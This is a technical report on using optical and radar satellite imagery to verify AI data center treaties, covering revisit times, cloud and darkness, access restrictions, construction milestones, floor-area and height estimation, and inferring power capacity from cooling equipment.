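Even a verifier who knows a data center's location has to wait for a satellite to pass over it. The wait depends on how many satellites there are and when they pass. For cameras, it also depends on clouds, which often hid close to half the scene on CORONA's first films.

### Three hundred satellites treated as one fleet

Igor Moric, a researcher at Princeton University, estimated these waits for commercial satellites in *Capabilities of Commercial Satellite Earth Observation Systems and Applications for Nuclear Verification* (2022). Moric listed 300 optical and radar systems that were operating in September 2021, had a resolution of 5 m or better and offered their images to the public, then simulated their coverage as a single fleet. According to the journal's *Editors' Note* (2022), a program called SaVoir used the satellites' orbits and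 sensors to calculate the average revisit time, which is the average interval between chances to image the same area.

According to lecture slides by Moric, the average revisit time for the northern hemisphere at a resolution of 5 m was under six hours with optical satellites and under two hours with radar. Images that coarse can show a data hall being built, but not the equipment around it. At resolutions finer than a meter, the averages for most of the Earth were under 15 hours for black-and-white optical images and under five hours for radar.

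Radar offered more chances to see a site, even though most of the satellites carried cameras, probably because radar satellites can also use their night passes. The editors list orbits and sensors as inputs, but not weather, so the optical figures are best read as chances to point a camera at a site, and cloud would block the view in some of those cases.

Nobody can hire the merged fleet, either. It includes American, European, Chinese and Russian satellites, and a verifier would need an account with every operator. Individual fleets were much slower. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) licenses American imaging satellites and compares them with foreign ones. Its benchmark for foreign X-band radar at the end of 2021 was an average of 24 hours (NOAA, 2022).

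The average time between passes can also be short even when one gap is long. Moric explains in the supplement to the paper that most imaging satellites cross any given place at about the same solar time each day, because operators want the shadows in their pictures to match. Optical passes therefore bunch together. According to NOAA (2023), China's Jilin-1 fleet of 64 satellites could return to a site every 15 minutes in August 2022, but only between 9 a.m. and 12:30 p.m. Coverage was thinner until 5 p.m., and there was none from then until morning.

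Excluding the thin afternoon coverage, there are 15 passes a day, all between 9:00 and 12:30. The average interval over the day is 24/15, or 1.6 hours. But the average wait for the next pass after a random moment is almost nine hours, because that moment will most likely fall in the 20.5-hour gap.

### Radar fleets since 2021

Moric's radar figures are out of date, and the growth in satellites since then helps verifiers. ICEYE, the Finnish company that runs the largest commercial radar fleet, had 11 satellites when Moric counted. It launched 22 in 2025, according to Janes (2025), and had launched 76 by July 2026, according to Aviation & Defence Universe (2026). *ICEYE lança quatro satélites de radar em órbita com Falcon 9* (Rockweew, 2026) reports four more in October, and *ICEYE Launches Three SAR Satellites Including MDA CHORUS X-Band Spacecraft* (SatNews, 2026) reports another three, which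 brings the total launched to at least 83.

The other commercial fleets are smaller. According to newspace.im's *SAR (Synthetic Aperture Radar) Constellations* (2025), by the end of 2025 Capella Space had launched 17 satellites, Japan's iQPS 14, China's PIESAT 12, Umbra 10 and Japan's Synspective 7.

These are launch totals, and fewer satellites are available to customers. Some have stopped working or were prototypes. Umbra was operating five satellites while NASA tested its images in 2024 and 2025. Many of ICEYE's satellites belong to governments, including Greece and Poland, and presumably serve their owners first. Even so, the fleets have grown several times over. Doubling the number of evenly spaced satellites halves the average time between chances to image a site, so a buyer with access to every fleet could plausibly get a chance at a sub-meter radar image every hour or two today. This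 estimate is an extrapolation from Moric's figures.

China has its own radar satellites, both commercial and in the state's Gaofen program. In October 2024 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, ranked the world's commercial imaging satellites. SpaceNews reported that the center put ICEYE first for radar revisit. According to China in Space's *Chinese commercial imaging spacecraft pull ahead of U.S. counterparts*, the center put China first for optical revisit and for radar in the C-band, which has a longer wavelength than X-band.

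The public radar missions Sentinel-1 and NISAR revisit sites less often and produce coarser images than commercial satellites, but they image most land on a fixed schedule. The European Space Agency's Sentinel-1 has a best resolution of about 5 m. One of its two satellites failed in December 2021, and the agency launched new ones in December 2024 and November 2025. A pair of them can return to exactly the same track every six days. NISAR, which NASA and the Indian space agency launched in July 2025, does so every 12 days. If someone becomes suspicious in May about a field that was empty in January, Sentinel-1 will probably have a January image, while a commercial satellite in spotlight mode will have one only if somebody ordered it.

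### What cloud does to the wait

If cloud covers a site on 80% of days and each day's weather is independent, an optical satellite that passes once a day has a 0.8ⁿ chance of getting no clear view in n days. That chance is 51% over three days, 11% over ten and 0.1% over thirty.

Cloudy days tend to follow cloudy days, so the chance of a clear view is not independent from day to day. If 80% of days are cloudy overall and a cloudy day has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the chance of no clear view in n days is 0.8 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹. That is 65% over three days, 31% over ten and 3.8% over thirty. The 90% is illustrative, and the true value varies by place and season. Compared with independent days, this persistence hardly changes the three-day figure, but it makes a month with no clear view about 30 times as likely.

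Sunshine records roughly show how data center regions differ, since optical satellites can usually see the ground when the sun reaches it. The table uses rounded long-term figures and understates the chance of failure because it assumes one pass a day and treats each day's cloud cover as independent. Guiyang is the capital of Guizhou, the Chinese province where Huawei, Tencent and others have built large data centers. Singapore stands in for Johor, the Malaysian state just across the strait.

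| Place | Share of daylight hours with sun | No clear view in 3 days | No clear view in 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guiyang, January | about 15% | 61% | 20% |
| Guiyang, whole year | about 25% | 42% | 6% |
| Singapore | about 45% | 17% | 0.3% |
| Abilene, Texas | about 70% | 3% | under 0.01% |

The type of cloud matters as well as the amount. In Johor, much of the cloud builds up in separate heaps during the day, so several passes in one morning have a fair chance of finding a gap. In winter in Guizhou, a weather front often stalls over the plateau and covers it with unbroken cloud for days, so even fifteen optical satellites passing in one morning would photograph only cloud. Extra optical satellites therefore help much less in Guizhou than in Johor, while extra radar satellites help equally in both.

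In the Nordic countries, darkness limits optical imaging in winter. Luleå in northern Sweden, where Meta has a large data center, lies at 65.6° north. At the winter solstice it has about three hours of daylight, and the sun rises only about a degree above the horizon. A hall 20 m high then casts a shadow most of a kilometer long, which would cover much of the equipment an analyst wants to see. Near Narvik in Norway, which developers chose in 2025 for a large AI campus, the sun does not rise for about a month, so an optical satellite could get nothing useful even in clear weather.

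### Months for a building, hours for an event

These gaps do little to hide a building. Over a year or more of construction, a verifier who wants one clear picture a month would usually get it, even under persistent cloud. In the example with 90% persistence, about one month in 26 would have no clear picture, and the next month's picture would show anything built in the meantime. At Narvik, darkness prevents optical imaging for a month or two each winter, but pictures taken in February would show a hall built during that time.

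*Seeing through the storm*, an article in The Space Review, includes an optical and a radar image of a site of similar size, Intel's chip factory under construction in Ohio. Cloud hides part of the site in the optical image, but the radar image shows all of it. The images come from EOS Data Analytics, a company that sells satellite analysis, and the caption overstates what radar provides, including a map of "material density", which a radar image can't give. The images do show that radar can capture a big construction site on a day when a camera can't. But waiting for a clearer day would probably have worked just as well for following the construction.

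Radar is more valuable when the date matters. Suppose that a party promises to stop construction on January 1. If the last clear optical image dates from December 20 and the next from January 12, new steel in the second image proves nothing, because workers could have put it up in December. Radar images from December 31 and January 2 would narrow the question to two days. (They would also have to show the steel clearly enough to compare, preferably from the same angle.)

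Short events are even harder to catch. A crew might take six hours to unload a large transformer, at a time the verifier does not know. If passes are random and Moric's sub-meter figures are the average intervals between them, the chance of at least one radar pass during the work is 1 − exp(−6/5), or 70%. For an optical satellite it is 1 − exp(−6/15), or 33%, and it falls to about 8% if clouds block four passes in five. These estimates are rough because Moric's intervals were upper limits from 2021, which makes the chances too low, and because they assume that somebody has ordered an image on every pass, which makes them too high.

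In a short-notice check, like the INF Treaty's open roofs, the verifier picks the moment, so it could time its demand to suit a satellite's pass. If its satellites carried only cameras, it would also have to wait for a forecast of clear skies, and the other side could use the same forecast to anticipate the demand.

### Limits of "all-weather" radar

X-band radar passes through clouds almost unaffected because the droplets are so small compared with its wavelength, but heavy rain weakens it. By the International Telecommunication Union's standard formula, rain falling at 25 mm an hour weakens a 10 GHz signal by roughly 0.6 to 0.7 decibels per kilometer. If the rain fills the lowest 4 km of the atmosphere and the beam crosses it at 45°, the signal travels about 11 km through rain on the way down and back, and the echo loses around four-fifths of its power. A tropical downpour over Johor could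 therefore darken or distort part of an image. Such storms usually pass within hours, so the verifier could take another picture unless it needed one from that particular hour.

Ordering a radar image can cause more trouble than the weather. Between September 2024 and August 2025, 13 research teams tested Umbra's images for NASA. *Umbra SAR Principal Investigator Evaluation Summary* (Bell, Nickeson and Policelli, 2026) reports that the teams liked how quickly images arrived, which in several wildfire cases was less than three hours after the order. But satellites sometimes missed an order, and the teams wanted better automatic notice when that happened. They also found few suitable images in the archive and had to order most of what they used.

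The satellites also viewed the same place from so many angles that the teams struggled to build a consistent series of images, and they could not easily repeat an earlier view. A verifier could therefore have several images a day of a campus but few that it could compare reliably. The revisit times in Moric's survey apply to getting any image at all, while the wait for coherent change detection is generally days.

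Bell and colleagues also describe location errors on land from about 8 m to more than 300 m. An analyst can line up two images of a known campus using its buildings, but a 300 m error could put an isolated structure on the wrong side of a fence.

A standard Umbra scene covers 5 by 5 km, which is enough for almost any campus but very small for searching a region. Guizhou has an area of about 176,000 km², so covering it once would take about 7,000 scenes. Umbra's newer scan mode captures strips of 8 by 100 km at a resolution of 2 m, and would need about 220 of them. A verifier looking for undeclared sites would do better to start with daily optical maps or Sentinel-1, then order Umbra images of suspicious places.

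Those orders compete with other customers' orders. ICEYE plans to double its capacity by late 2027 because demand from European militaries is surging (Ruitenberg, 2026, *ICEYE to double radar-satellite capacity by late 2027 as demand surges*). On August 5, 2026, the National Reconnaissance Office signed contracts with Capella, ICEYE's American branch and Umbra for new and archived radar images (*Capella, Iceye and Umbra awarded NRO contracts for radar data*, 2026). In an international crisis, such customers would probably want more images just when a treaty body did.

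Price is a smaller obstacle, at least for governments. Assuming $1,000 per radar image, imaging 100 sites once a day would cost $36.5 million a year. A research group could not pay that but could afford occasional images. Airbus charges in the low hundreds of dollars for a single high-resolution optical image, according to *Blind Spots* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review.

### Who decides what a verifier may buy

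American companies operate much of the commercial fleet, and since 1992 each has needed a government license. The license lets the government order a company to withhold images for national security reasons, a power known as shutter control. CJR reports that the government has never formally used it. Regulators also have a commercial reason for restraint, because customers who can't buy an image from an American company will buy a similar one abroad, according to SatNews (2026). In July 2023 NOAA loosened the rules for radar by removing all of its temporary license conditions on X-band SAR, according to Breaking Defense (2023).

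Governments have other ways to cut off images. In 2025 the United States temporarily suspended Ukraine's access to unclassified commercial imagery that it had bought and shared. On March 6, 2026, a few days into the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, the American company Planet Labs began delaying the release of new images of the Gulf region by four days. Within a week it had lengthened the delay to 14 days and extended it to all of Iran. On April 4 it began withholding the images indefinitely, except in selected cases. Planet said the US government had asked all satellite imagery providers to do the same, according to a Reuters report (Shakil, 2026). The request was voluntary. Vantor, another American company, told CJR it had received no explicit request, though it too restricted access.

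Researchers and journalists found substitutes. The investigative group Bellingcat used Sentinel-1 radar data to map damage across Iran and the Gulf, and others bought optical images from Airbus or Asian suppliers. Sentinel-1 worked for damage spread over whole districts, but it is too coarse to identify chillers and transformers. The US government can also pressure foreign suppliers. In May 2026, it sanctioned three Chinese companies for providing satellite images to Iran.

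The blackout concerned a war, and its stated purpose was to protect troops and civilians. A data center agreement in peacetime might never provoke anything similar. But many of the largest AI data centers are in the United States, and a verifier that relied on American companies to watch them would depend on the government it was checking. China could use its own satellites. Germany, Poland, Portugal and several other countries have been buying radar satellites, and Germany signed a €1.7 billion deal with ICEYE and the arms company Rheinmetall in December 2025. A party with no satellites would need both a budget and a guarantee in the agreement that operators will keep selling it images of the declared sites, including during a dispute.

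## Confirming that a facility exists, its floor area and its construction

On October 15, 2024, Khazna Data Centers, the largest data center builder in the Middle East and North Africa, announced that it had broken ground on a data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. The planned facility had a footprint of 100,000 m² and 20 data halls of 5 MW each. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) compared Khazna's announcements with free optical images taken between May 2024 and November 2025.

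### Builders' announcements and what the images showed

Khazna's first claim was accurate. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before the announcement shows the outline of the site and a dark line of disturbed ground. Sentinel-2 is a European public satellite mission with optical cameras and a resolution of 10 m. A sharper image from November 16 shows that the line is the start of a paved road. Preparations had begun months earlier. An image from May 3 already shows two fenced construction yards and some white storage units.

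The images do not support the second claim, which Khazna made on April 21, 2025, that the "steel structures" were complete. An image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations and bare ground where the eastern part of the hall would stand. That image is 18 days older than the press release, so on its own it leaves some doubt, but later images remove most of it. On May 28 and June 10 the foundations were still in progress, with pale material, probably concrete slabs, going down over a dark base layer. On August 22 the steel was only nearing completion, and the eastern end still had none. By November 13 the roof was well advanced.

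FAS concludes that the press release was either optimistic or timed to make the project look further along than it was. It also acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", and a party to a treaty could use the same excuse. Khazna also pushed back the opening date. In October 2024 it expected the data center to be operating by the third quarter of 2025, although data centers usually take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. By April 2025 it was promising an "initial project phase" for December 2026.

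An agreement could avoid arguments over wording by defining its milestones in advance. FAS proposes eight stages: site clearing, planning of the data hall, foundations, steel framing, roofing, cladding, installation of cooling and electrical equipment, and commissioning. Most change the outside of the site, but planning happens on paper and much of commissioning happens indoors. The foundation stage is worth photographing carefully because the exposed floor may show how many rows of racks the builder intends to install, and the roof will later hide it permanently.

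SynMax, a company that analyzes satellite images, did something similar for many American projects in 2026 and found that about 40% of the sites risked delay. According to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*, which summarizes a Financial Times report, SynMax looks for milestones such as cleared land and foundations. It then checks them against permits, public statements and interviews on the ground, so the 40% figure doesn't come from images alone.

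One of the sites is a campus in Shackelford County, Texas, that Oracle is developing for OpenAI. The plan was for ten buildings and 1.4 GW, with delivery in the second half of 2026. Images from early April 2026 showed six cleared plots, with construction on only one. SynMax thought one building might be ready by the end of the year but considered 2027 more realistic. At another OpenAI-linked site, in Milam County, where 1.2 GW is planned, SynMax found one building under construction.

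OpenAI, Oracle and the Milam County developer, SB Energy, all said that work was on schedule. Their statements may be consistent with the images, which show how much had been built by April. Whether work was on schedule also depends on a private timetable and on how quickly the companies can put up the remaining buildings. A verifier could better assess such claims if the builder had to declare its timetable in advance.

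FAS and SynMax both knew where to look, but Epoch AI often has to find a site first. It mostly starts from company announcements, news stories, databases and social media posts, and turns to satellite images when these give only a rough location. For example, after reading in the New York Times about Amazon data centers in Mississippi, its researchers searched images of Madison County and found a large area of freshly cleared land with buildings on it. They identified the buildings by comparing them with a known Amazon data center in Indiana. They also find sites by accident, as when they were looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in Ohio and came across Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby.

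As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database, built mostly from public sources, covered 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Thirteen months earlier, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put the figure at about 15%, from 13 large American sites. The 46% measures how much capacity Epoch AI has catalogued, not the share of data centers that a satellite search would detect. Most of the covered sites are in the United States, where permits and local news are plentiful, and the researchers give priority to the largest sites that opened in 2024 or later. Much of the missing capacity could be at visible sites that they have not yet examined.

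### What radar should add at each stage

Apart from the documents, all of this work used optical images. FAS mentions radar only as a topic for future research, so the case for radar has to rest on physics and tests on other structures.

Radar would have added little at Ajman, where the desert sky is usually clear, but it could help more in cloudier Central Europe. In *Toward Seasonal Guidelines for Robust Deep-Learning Sentinel-2 Building Detection*, Romaszewski, Drejer and colleagues (2026) collected Sentinel-2 images of the Warsaw area with little cloud. The images covered 65 dates between April 2019 and July 2025, with none between November 2022 and August 2023. The researchers wanted clean images for training a model, and an analyst checking only whether a hall was standing could have used cloudier ones. Even so, a gap that long matters because a site can go from groundbreaking to 1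 GW in a year, the shortest build time in Epoch AI's 2025 data (the longest was 3.6 years). Eight construction stages spread evenly over a year would last six or seven weeks each. Sentinel-1, the public radar mission, would take roughly four to eight images during each stage if it returned every six to 12 days.

Clearing should be visible even in these coarse images. Crops and trees scatter microwaves in many directions, and removing them usually changes the brightness of the ground. A cleared plot of 300 by 100 m fills 300 pixels of 10 m each. Averaging them would reduce speckle by a factor of about 17 if the pixels were independent, but neighboring pixels overlap, so the gain is smaller. Harvests and rain also change the brightness, so one darker field would be weak evidence of clearing. In a desert, where there may be no vegetation to remove, comparing phase would probably work better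 because dry ground keeps its coherence well.

Foundations are probably the hardest construction stage to identify with radar. A finished concrete slab is flat and smooth, so it should look dark, like a parking lot. Steel framing should be the easiest, because its beams and columns meet at right angles and send strong echoes back to the satellite. At Ajman, the framed part of the hall should have appeared as a bright patch and the eastern end as a dark one. A sharp radar image from late April 2025 could have tested Khazna's claim in any weather.

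Once the roof is on, the radar beam no longer reaches the steel frame inside. The bright patch the frame produced should fade, leaving a mostly dark roof with a bright line where the near wall meets the ground. Radar might not distinguish roofing from cladding, since both cover the frame at about the same time. Cooling and power equipment would then add rows of bright points along the walls, which would show that something had been added, but not necessarily what it was.

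### A test at sea

The nearest published test of these ideas comes from wind farms. In *Global Offshore Wind Infrastructure*, Hoeser, Bachofer and Kuenzer (2026) used Sentinel-1 to follow construction at 15,606 offshore locations between 2016 and early 2025. They reduced each radar image to a single line of brightness values across the location. Open water gives no strong peak, and a foundation gives one peak in the middle. A finished turbine gives a second peak on the side toward the satellite, because layover shifts the echo from the machinery housing at the top of the tower. They then used a set of rules to assign every image to a construction stage.

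The team checked the rules against expert labels for 553 locations. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real cases found, and has a maximum of 1. The score was 0.96 for distinguishing water, foundations and finished turbines, but 0.71 for ships and support platforms. The time series also showed that all five turbines were missing from Hywind Scotland, a floating wind farm, when the operator towed them to Norway for maintenance in 2024.

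The histories of individual sites were less reliable than one would expect from the 0.96. The method identified every phase in the right order for only 35% of the labeled locations. One spurious change of stage could look like a broken promise, so an analyst should check the image behind each reported change before anyone makes an accusation.

The system that searched for structures in the North Sea also missed new foundations. It missed 262 of 5,419 structures, mostly in a cluster under construction at Dogger Bank. It searched an image made from the median brightness over three months, which suppresses speckle and passing ships. The median also removed foundations installed near the end of that period, because most of the images showed open water there. Hoeser and colleagues conclude that finding the first signs of construction without already knowing the location remains unsolved. Their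 task was easier at sea, where a metal structure stands out against a dark and fairly uniform background, than it would be on land, where a new slab lies among roads, sheds and fields that also change.

The wind-farm study used only the strength of the echoes. Coherent change detection is of little use while a building site is busy, but it could help when work is supposed to have stopped. Epoch AI reports from optical images that construction of the second phase of Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin paused in January 2025. If an agreement required such a pause, the verifier would want to confirm that crews had stayed away for months. Fresh vehicle tracks would show up in a coherence map, but snow and rain would too, so the analyst would need to compare the site with a quiet paved area nearby. This is an inference from the Australian trials on farmland and would need testing on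 a real construction site.

### Measuring the floor area

For a hall of 300 by 100 m, placing every edge too far out by a distance e, in meters, overstates the area by

(300 + 2e)(100 + 2e) / 30,000 − 1

The error is about 3% when e = 1 m, which an image with sub-meter resolution can in principle achieve. It rises to 28% when e = 10 m, which is quite possible with Sentinel-1, where 10 m is a single pixel.

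Even in a sharp image, an analyst can get the hall's area wrong by measuring between the wrong edges. Suppose the hall is 100 m wide and 20 m high, and its long side faces the satellite at an incidence angle of 45°, so that layover and shadow are 20 m each. Measuring from the bright line at the foot of the near wall to the far edge of the roof gives a width of 80 m, because layover shifts the roof 20 m towards the satellite. If the roof is as dark as the shadow behind it, that edge may not be visible, and measuring to the end of the shadow gives 120 m. Either mistake changes the area by 20%.

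A second image taken from the opposite side solves this. It shows a bright line at the foot of the other wall, and the distance between that line and the one in the first image is the building's true width. The analyst has to align the images using something flat, such as the surrounding roads, because tall objects lean in opposite directions in the two images.

Coarse radar can exaggerate the size of a metal structure much more than this. *Deep learning-based object detection of offshore platforms on Sentinel-1 Imagery* (Spanier, Hoeser and Kuenzer, 2025) reports that an offshore platform measuring 120 by 70 m can appear as a patch of about 290 by 230 m, nearly eight times its real area. Layover and echoes that bounce between the platform and the sea both contribute. A plain hall on land should be exaggerated less, but outlining the bright pixels would still be a bad way to measure it.

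Automatic mapping of buildings from radar has improved since *SpaceNet 6* (Shermeyer, Hogan and colleagues, 2020) provided an early benchmark. It used half-meter X-band radar images of the port of Rotterdam, taken from an aircraft, with outlines of about 48,000 buildings. A building counted as found if the overlap between its predicted and true outlines was at least half of their combined area. The neural network had an F1 score of only 0.21, or 0.135 without prior training on optical images. This network was a starting point for a competition, and a similar baseline for optical images had scored about the same a few years earlier.

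The detection rate also varied widely with building size. The network found about a tenth of buildings with a footprint near 100 m² and about half of the much larger ones. It did best on buildings around 20 m tall and worse on taller ones, probably because of layover. Data halls are very large and fairly low, so they are among the easier targets.

More recently, Prexl, Recla and Schmitt (*SARFormer*, 2025) trained a model on more than 200 images from the German satellite TerraSAR-X and tested it on Berlin and Vancouver, which were not in the training data. With one image of an area, the best version had a mean overlap score of 0.69 for building footprints, where 1 is a perfect match. With two images from different angles, it reached about 0.74. These scores measure the overlap of mapped areas, so they are not comparable with the Rotterdam scores, which count buildings. The results show that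 satellite radar can map ordinary buildings in unfamiliar cities fairly well, but they do not establish that it can place the edges of a data hall to within a meter.

Optical images usually outperform radar in studies that compare the two. *BRIGHT* (2025), a collection of images for mapping damage after disasters, reports a fairly small difference. When each was paired with a clear optical image from before the disaster, optical images from afterward had an overlap score of 69.76% and radar images had 65.56%. The gap was wider in *GeoFormer* (2026), which estimated the share of each 100 m square covered by buildings. Leaving out the optical data increased the error by 45%, compared with 16% for leaving out the radar data.

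Forty-six teams entered a 2026 competition based on BRIGHT. *Advancing All-Weather Building Damage Mapping to the Instance Level* (2026) describes how both winning teams located the buildings in the earlier optical image and used the later radar image to judge the damage. A verifier could take a similar approach to a data center. The footprint of a finished hall does not change, so the verifier can wait for a clear day to measure it in an optical image, then use radar to check for an extension or a new building between clear days.

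### Reading the height

Floor area also depends on the number of floors. A hall of 300 by 100 m has 30,000 m² on one floor and 60,000 m² on two, a much bigger difference than any likely error in measuring the building's edges. Height can help estimate the number of floors, but ceiling heights vary, and a tall hall could have a single floor with a lot of ductwork above it.

The same distortions that make the width difficult to read reveal the height. If the near edge of the roof appears a distance a in front of the foot of the wall, the layover formula gives

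h = a tan θ

where θ is again the incidence angle. The shadow provides a second estimate. In the image, the dark band behind a hall is longer than the shadow on the ground, because the far edge of the roof has also moved toward the satellite. If the band has length D, then

h = D sin θ cos θ

and a band of 40 m at 45° means a height of 20 m. Both methods assume level ground and edges that the analyst can identify. Equipment or a second hall standing in the shadow would cut the band short and make the building seem lower.

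Optical images allow a similar calculation of building height from the shadow's length and the sun's position. *Spatially explicit feature importance for building height estimation* (2026) used this method but limited the results to between 3 and 110 m, because neighboring buildings hid or merged with some of the shadows and produced implausible values.

Prexl and colleagues trained their model to estimate building height from layover. Its average error in the test cities was 5.1 m with one image and 4.1 m with two, and it tended to underestimate height. Some of the error came from misaligned maps and from buildings that had changed between the radar image and the reference survey. Although an isolated, flat-roofed hall should be easier to measure than the buildings on a Berlin street, an error of 4 m is about the height of a floor, so such a model could not reliably distinguish a two-story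 hall from a three-story one.

Counting floors may work better during steel framing. Layover shifts high beams farther than low ones, so the floors of an open frame might appear as separate parallel lines in a sharp radar image. The method would need testing, and it would work only until the walls and roof were on.

### Searching a country

Either sensor can easily confirm that large buildings stand at declared coordinates. Undeclared data centers are harder to identify because in the early stages they look like any other large building. A warehouse goes through the same clearing, foundations, steel and roof. The May 2024 image of Ajman, for example, showed nothing that pointed to a data center.

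A data center starts to look different from other large buildings when its equipment arrives. Epoch AI looks for cooling units, backup generators and a substation together, since any one of them could belong to something else, such as a factory with a substation or a refrigerated warehouse with cooling units. Looking for the combination can still miss a data center. Amazon's standard data center buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, although one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. FAS adds that a substation beside a hall may serve an unrelated neighbor.

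Radar could make it even harder to tell data centers from warehouses. Truck trailers parked at loading docks and many backup generators are both long metal boxes spaced regularly along a wall, so they might look almost the same in a single radar image. Repeated images should help, because trailers come and go while generators stay in place. Radar suits this task because the verifier could order several images in a week, whatever the weather. The test would still fail if a warehouse stood idle all week, because its trailers would not move.

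Suppose, for illustration, that a country has 20,000 buildings as large as a data hall, and 20 of them are undeclared data centers. A method that recognizes 90% of data centers and wrongly flags 1% of other buildings would find 18 of the 20, along with about 200 false alarms. Checking every candidate with a sharp image, at $1,000 each, would cost a little over $200,000. A government could easily afford that, even with ten times as many false alarms. The two missed data centers would be a bigger worry, because nothing would prompt anyone to look at them again.

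Nobody knows yet whether a real method could do as well as this. FAS considers automated detection of data centers still mostly conceptual and doubts that analysts could reliably pick out even very large ones without being told where to look. Epoch AI's success in Madison County depended on a newspaper story that narrowed the search to one county, and on a familiar Amazon design. A state hiding a data center could keep it out of the news and give it an unfamiliar shape.

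## Estimating power capacity from cooling and electrical equipment

Cooling equipment is a better guide than floor area to how much computing a data hall can hold, because operators pack racks far more densely in some halls than in others. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, which the operator has to remove as fast as the chips produce it. The chillers and cooling towers that do this mostly stand outdoors, where Epoch AI considers them hard to hide. Installing too few would force the operator to slow its chips on hot days, and installing far too many would waste money, so the amount of equipment should track the site's power capacity. It doesn't show how much power the site is drawing, because a fan takes up the same room whether or not it is running.

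### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI built a model from this idea. The analyst first identifies the type of cooling equipment. An air-cooled chiller blows outdoor air over coils filled with refrigerant, while a cooling tower evaporates some of its water, which removes much more heat with the same amount of air. To gauge the equipment's size, the analyst then counts the units and their fans, and measures the diameter of the fans and the floor space of each unit. Epoch AI found strong relationships between size and cooling capacity in the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model uses one formula for air-cooled chillers, based on the number of fans, and another for cooling towers.

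Two more steps convert cooling into electricity:

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead is needed because the equipment also removes heat from power supplies and lighting. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is normally the energy a whole facility uses over some period divided by the energy its computers use. Peak PUE is the most power the facility can use divided by the most its computers can use. It tends to be a little higher than average PUE because cooling works hardest on hot summer days. Unless it has better information, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for big cloud companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for everyone else. Using 1.4 instead of 1.2 raises the estimate of facility power from the same image by 17%.

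SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2* gives a rule of thumb that cooling takes 60 to 80% of the electricity that does not go to the computers, which leaves 20 to 40% for electrical losses, lighting and offices. With a peak PUE of 1.4, each megawatt of IT power comes with 0.4 MW of other uses. The part not used for cooling, 0.08 to 0.16 MW, becomes heat that the cooling system must remove along with the heat from the computers. The cooling overhead, or the ratio of heat removed to IT power, is then about 1.08 to 1.16. A site with 100 MW of cooling capacity would have 86 to 93 MW of IT power and 121 to 130 MW of facility power.

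The boundary between IT power and other facility power is partly a convention. SemiAnalysis points out that the fans inside a server usually count as IT load. Replacing them with liquid cooling can therefore raise a site's PUE while lowering its total consumption. An agreement that limited IT power would have to specify whether those fans count toward the limit.

### One building in Omaha

Epoch AI demonstrates the model on a building at Google's data center in Omaha. The building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 m in diameter, and the model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 15 MW per fan. A permit document states that the towers can handle 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By industry convention, 3 gallons a minute correspond to one cooling tower ton, which is 4,396 W of heat, so the permit implies

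144,480 / 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 212 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%.

This is a good result for an estimate from above, but the permit gives the water flow rather than the heat removed. The conversion to heat is correct only if the water cools by 10 °F (5.6 °C) in the tower. If it cooled by only 5 °F, the same flow would carry away half as much heat.

The cooling capacity is also hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's own directory entry for the campus, which lists about 79 MW of IT power for each finished building. At a peak PUE of 1.2, each building would use 95 MW in total. The cooling capacity should fall between those two figures, but it is more than twice as high. The entry does not explain the difference. Google may have installed spare towers, or the water may cool by less than the convention assumes. If 79 MW is right, an analyst relying only on the towers would have estimated the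 IT power at 175 MW or more. The close match with the permit therefore supports the model's estimate of the equipment, but it does not show that analysts can infer IT power from that equipment.

### How far off the estimates are

According to manufacturers' specifications, a unit's cooling capacity can be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on operating conditions. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. Where it had another reference value, such as an estimate of IT power from the number of chips, the model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of that value. The model is probably less accurate than that range suggests, because Epoch AI initially found larger errors and then tuned the model using the same reference data. Another analysis suggests that 80% of Epoch AI's IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

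An error of a factor of 1.4 is large for verifying a treaty. Suppose an agreement caps IT power at 100 MW and the verifier estimates that a site has 140 MW. If errors in both directions are equally likely, there is about a one in ten chance that the site complies with the cap. With an estimate of 110 MW, the verifier would have little basis for accusing anyone of a violation. The model is much better suited to distinguishing a 100 MW site from a 500 MW one.

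All of this assumes that the analyst has identified the equipment correctly. When Epoch AI applied its cooling tower formula to Microsoft's Fairwater data center, it got 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The units turned out to be air-cooled condensers. A rough calculation shows why the mistake matters so much. Each fan in Omaha removes 15 MW through an opening of 24 m², or about 0.6 MW per square meter. A large air-cooled chiller might have 24 fans, each a little under a meter across, and remove 1.5 to 2 MW, which is only 0.11 to 0.15 MW per square meter. Mistaking air cooling for evaporative cooling could therefore inflate an estimate about fivefold, enough to turn 300 MW into 1.5 GW. (The ratio for Fairwater's own units may be different.)

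Epoch AI caught the error because the estimate was absurd. An underestimate would be harder to notice, since 60 MW is a believable figure for a building with a capacity of 300 MW.

Epoch AI leaves Amazon's standard buildings out of its cooling model because they have no obvious fans to count. Epoch AI expects this design to become less viable as chips produce more heat in the same space. For now, analysts have to estimate the power of these buildings from permits, company statements or electrical equipment.

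### Substations and turbines at Colossus

xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, shows what the electrical equipment can add. The site has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers, so an analyst has to sort them before using the model. FAS reports that Epoch AI's calculations gave a range of roughly 200 to 500 MW, against a published expected capacity of 300 MW. The range includes the right answer, but its top is two and a half times its bottom.

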